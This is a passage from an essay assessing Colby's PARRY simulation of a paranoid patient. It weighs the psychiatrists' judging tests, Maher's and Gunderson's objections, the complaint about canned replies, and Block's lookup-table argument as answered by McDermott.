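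This is a sound defence, but it limits what Colby could claim. A plane shows that flapping is not the only way to fly, but it doesn't show how a bird moves its wings. Similarly, a successful PARRY would show only that its rules were one way to produce paranoid-sounding talk. Even that conclusion is generous, because people had written the program's sentences, and judges were no better at spotting the program when it gave those sentences in random order.

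In the body of their 1971 paper, Colby's team call PARRY a good simulation of a paranoid patient, but in the abstract they call it a successful simulation of "paranoid processes". By the team's own definition, the second claim goes too far. The judges had seen only replies, so their ratings could support a claim about how a patient talks in an interview, but not about what goes on in his mind.

When psychiatrists rated PARRY on twelve scales, its ratings differed significantly from those of patients on seven, so its functional equivalence was partial at best. The philosophical objections below do not affect that finding, or the modest claim that PARRY imitated some of the behaviour psychiatrists call paranoid.

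### How much support did the theory get?

Colby's claim of slight support has a reasonable basis. Had the rules produced cheerful, trusting replies, he would have had to change them. But how much a success supports a theory depends on how likely the same success would have been if the theory were false:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (chance of passing if the theory is true ÷ chance of passing if it is false)

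In an invented example, a program built on the true theory would pass nine times in ten, and a program built on a false one eight times in ten. A pass would then multiply the odds that the theory is true by 1.125, which would raise its probability from 50 per cent to about 53 per cent. The machine question seems to have been a test of this sort, because RANDOM-PARRY, which had no working theory, did about as well as PARRY.

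Magaro and Shulman, two of the 1981 commentators, asked whether another emotion would have worked as well as shame, which drives paranoia in Colby's later theory. The program's history suggests that one might have. PARRY 1 had no separate mechanism for shame, yet psychiatrists and computer scientists failed to identify the program in the early tests. Those results therefore cannot support the shame theory over the earlier, simpler one.

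Neither the strong and weak versions of PARRY nor RANDOM-PARRY tested one account of paranoia against another. A fairer trial would have compared programs that processed language equally well and had equally well-written replies. One might have been based on shame, another on fear, and a third on the older idea of love transformed into hate. If psychiatrists had rated the shame program as closer to real patients, Colby would have had evidence for the shame account in particular.

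Interviews also could not easily count against the theory. Colby and colleagues said the cause of the early brain damage diagnoses lay in the program's handling of language "rather than in our theory of the paranoid mode of behavior". They were probably right, but while the program handled language so poorly, they could blame most failures on that. Because failures seldom counted against the theory, successes gave it little support.

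### Whose idea of paranoia?

The psychologist Brendan Maher, another of the 1981 commentators, argued that Colby had measured psychiatrists' concept of paranoia. The judges could say whether PARRY talked as they expected a paranoid person to talk. If their expectations were wrong, a program could match them perfectly and still be an inaccurate model of paranoia.

PARRY's development gives this objection some weight. Colby and colleagues report that they checked the program's behaviour against their own idea of paranoia, then let dozens of psychiatrists and clinical psychologists interview it and used what they learned to improve it. They later asked other psychiatrists to judge the improved program. The builders, interviewers and judges came from the same professions and had probably learned to recognise paranoia in much the same way.

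Colby could point out that the judges also rated real patients, so they had more than a textbook description to compare PARRY with. Psychiatrists agreed unusually well about who was paranoid, but this shows only that they applied the label consistently, and they could still all be wrong about what caused the behaviour they recognised.

Maher cited a study by the psychologist David Rosenhan. *On Being Sane in Insane Places* (1973) reported that eight people with no mental illness went to twelve hospitals and complained of hearing voices. Every hospital admitted them. They then stopped pretending, but the staff did not recognise them as impostors and kept them for an average of 19 days. The journalist Susannah Cahalan cast serious doubt on this account in *The Great Pretender* (2019), so it is weaker evidence than it seemed in 1981.

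Maher's point holds without it. An actor may know exactly how a paranoid patient talks without sharing the patient's beliefs or fears. If clinicians accept the performance, they have learned something about their methods of diagnosis but nothing about what causes paranoia. This is a serious objection to treating the judges' verdict as support for Colby's theory. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that PARRY was a good simulation, provided that "paranoid" means what psychiatrists mean by it.

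### What would have supported the theory?

In 1971, Colby and colleagues called a successful simulation "a good first step towards explanation" and listed three further criteria, which they admitted they were still some distance from meeting.

One criterion was prediction, meaning that the model would gain explanatory force if it showed a property that descriptions of paranoia did not yet include and researchers then found it in patients. Another was that the model would pass a new test of paranoid processes, or show a property that researchers had only recently discovered in patients. The last was that someone would find a way to make the model less paranoid, and the same method would then work as a treatment for patients.

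All three would decide the matter without judges reading transcripts. The philosopher James Moor similarly asked in 1981 for predictions about real patients. PARRY 1 was explicit enough to yield some. A researcher could give patients the same compliment at different points in an interview and see whether their reactions changed with their mistrust, as the program's rules implied. If clinicians already knew about the pattern, however, finding it would only confirm that Colby had described paranoia well. Colby later predicted that people who become less sensitive to humiliation should use paranoid strategies less. This was a better prediction because it depended on the cause he proposed.

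The treatment criterion would be the most convincing, but PARRY 1 was poorly equipped to meet it. The program began every interview afresh, so an interviewer could not improve its condition from one session to the next. Its programmers could make it less paranoid by lowering a number, which a therapist cannot do with a patient.

Another approach was to look for evidence of the processes themselves. Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, had people think aloud while they solved problems and matched what they said with the steps a program took. This tests structural equivalence more directly than comparing final answers. In a passage that Colby and colleagues quote, Newell admitted that a person could judge each match but nobody had a technique for measuring the overall fit. The method would also be awkward with paranoid patients, who may not want to tell a stranger what they are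 thinking.

The philosopher Aaron Sloman distinguished shallow simulations, which reproduce only behaviour, from deep ones, which also reproduce the kind of mechanism behind it. PARRY looks shallow by this standard. Faught and colleagues in Colby's group described the paranoid mode as a modification of normal processes, so a deep simulation of it would presumably need those processes first, including the ability to follow an ordinary conversation. PARRY modelled the disturbance in detail but had very little of the normal processing that paranoia modifies.

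### Anger as a number

In his 1981 commentary, the philosopher Keith Gunderson argued that matching behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for matching inner processes. Different processes can produce the same replies, as Colby accepted, and the same processes can produce different behaviour. For example, two patients may share the same fears, yet one talks about them freely and the other says almost nothing.

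The second half of this argument gives Colby some defence if his program fails. A program that had the right theory of paranoia but handled English poorly might fail every interview, and its failure would not refute the theory. But Colby could not use that defence and also treat a pass as much support for his theory, because the defence implies that the interview is a poor guide to inner processes whatever the result.

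Gunderson also objected that modelling the signs of a feeling does not model the feeling. PARRY 1's anger was a number that affected its choice of sentence, and there is no reason to think that the program felt anything. Gunderson had criticised Turing's test in a similar way in *The Imitation Game* (1964). He imagined a player who puts a foot through a hole in a wall and has to say whether a man or a woman has stepped on it. A box that drops a rock on the foot might successfully replace the man, but we would learn little from this about what rocks can do.

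Whether PARRY's lack of felt shame matters to the theory of paranoia depends on the role shame plays in that theory. A model of an epidemic can predict how a disease will spread without infecting anyone. Similarly, if shame matters to paranoia only because it makes a person search for insults and blame others, a number that has the same effects may be enough. If the painfulness of shame also helps cause this behavior, the number leaves out part of the cause. Gunderson's objection is decisive only against someone who infers from PARRY's angry replies that PARRY was angry.

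### Does it matter that the replies were canned?

The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his online history of artificial intelligence, grants that psychiatrists often could not tell whether they were communicating with PARRY or with a paranoid person. He still writes that neither PARRY nor ELIZA could reasonably be described as intelligent. His reason in PARRY's case is that the programmer had constructed its remarks in advance and stored them in the computer's memory.

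Colby replied to this kind of complaint that something must be canned at some level. A program that composes its own sentences still needs a stored vocabulary and stored rules for combining words. People also rely on stock phrases, and nobody thinks a person less intelligent for saying "How do you do?" So the presence of stored material cannot settle whether a speaker is intelligent.

The size of the stored pieces does matter. Someone who has stored words and a grammar can produce a new sentence for a situation nobody foresaw. PARRY 1 mostly chose among whole sentences that its programmers had already made grammatical, meaningful and suitably paranoid. Colby's answer refutes the claim that anything canned is unintelligent, but it gives no reason to credit PARRY with the intelligence its programmers used in writing the sentences.

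Canned replies are not a serious flaw in the simulation, since a judge reads the same words wherever they come from. They are more of a problem for the theory behind it. Psychiatrists rated the wording of each reply, which the programmers had based on their sense of how a paranoid man talks, while the theory determined which reply PARRY gave.

### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block considered a program whose every reply was prepared in advance. His argument concerns conversation tests in general, not PARRY in particular. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, credits the computer scientist John McCarthy with a passing mention of the idea in 1956 and Block with the first thorough analysis.

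Block asks the reader to imagine every conversation that a judge and a machine could have in an hour. Programmers store all the conversations in which the machine's side sounds like a sensible person. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and types the next line. After each further sentence from the judge, it does the same with the conversations that match everything typed so far, until the hour is up. In a variant, the programmers store a single sensible reply for each point that a conversation could reach.

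Such a machine would pass an hour-long test, but Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. He inferred that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it, a view he called psychologism. Colby drew a similar distinction about paranoia. In his terms, the machine would be functionally but not structurally equivalent to a sensible person.

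Nobody could build the table. McDermott suggests a limit of 500 characters for each of the judge's messages. On a keyboard with 90 characters, the number of possible messages of that length is

90^500 ≈ 10^977

Block's machine would need a table with a reply to every possible opening message and to every possible message that might follow. That table would be too large to build in the observable universe, which contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Copeland and Diane Proudfoot argued in 2009 that the machine would therefore matter only if Turing had meant to define thinking, because a definition has to hold in every possible world. They read him as making the weaker claim that a machine which does well in the game, in the actual world, thinks. McDermott agrees that Turing was not offering a definition, but does not see what difference the possible worlds make.

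McDermott argues that the table might be intelligent after all. He thinks nobody can yet rule out that cognitive scientists will one day write a program that models a human mind. Programmers often transform a program so that it runs faster but gives the same results, for example by storing answers it would otherwise have to work out. Applying such transformations automatically and on an enormous scale could turn the model of the mind into Block's table, without anyone having to invent the replies. McDermott argues that anyone willing to credit the original program with mental states should credit the transformed version with them too.

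The argument works against the confident assertion that a table must be stupid, but it is less clear that it shows more than this. The transformation guarantees that the table will give the same replies as the original program, which makes the two functionally equivalent. But Block claimed that intelligence depends on the processing, which the transformation changes. A reader who agrees with Block can therefore accept every step of the argument except the last.

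The dispute does not help the case for PARRY. McDermott insists that the table must be exhaustive and not "some vaguely imagined set of tricks", but PARRY 1 was much closer to a set of tricks. It had replies for the subjects its programmers expected and fallbacks for everything else, and no one had derived its replies from a working model of a whole mind.

The size of Block's table helps explain why a restricted test is such weak evidence of thought. In a free conversation, a store of prepared replies soon becomes impossibly large. But a program that sorts everything an interviewer says into 50 classes, has three moods, and ignores the rest of the conversation needs only 150 lists of replies. PARRY 1 kept track of rather more than that, but it saved space in the same way, and judges who stayed on the expected subjects seldom forced it to do anything else.

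Descartes had foreseen this difficulty. Later in the passage that Colby and colleagues quote, he allows that machines might do some things as well as people or better. He thought their failures at other things would reveal them as machines, because a machine needs a special arrangement for each action, while reason is "a universal instrument" that serves in every situation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts a restricted game that Turing described in 1948, in which someone plays chess against a person and a program. Turing thought the player might find it quite difficult to tell which was which. A program's success in that game would be evidence of skill at chess. A program that can pass for a paranoid patient in a psychiatric interview has shown a similarly narrow ability, and the judge who asked PARRY about spilled milk had already found its limits.
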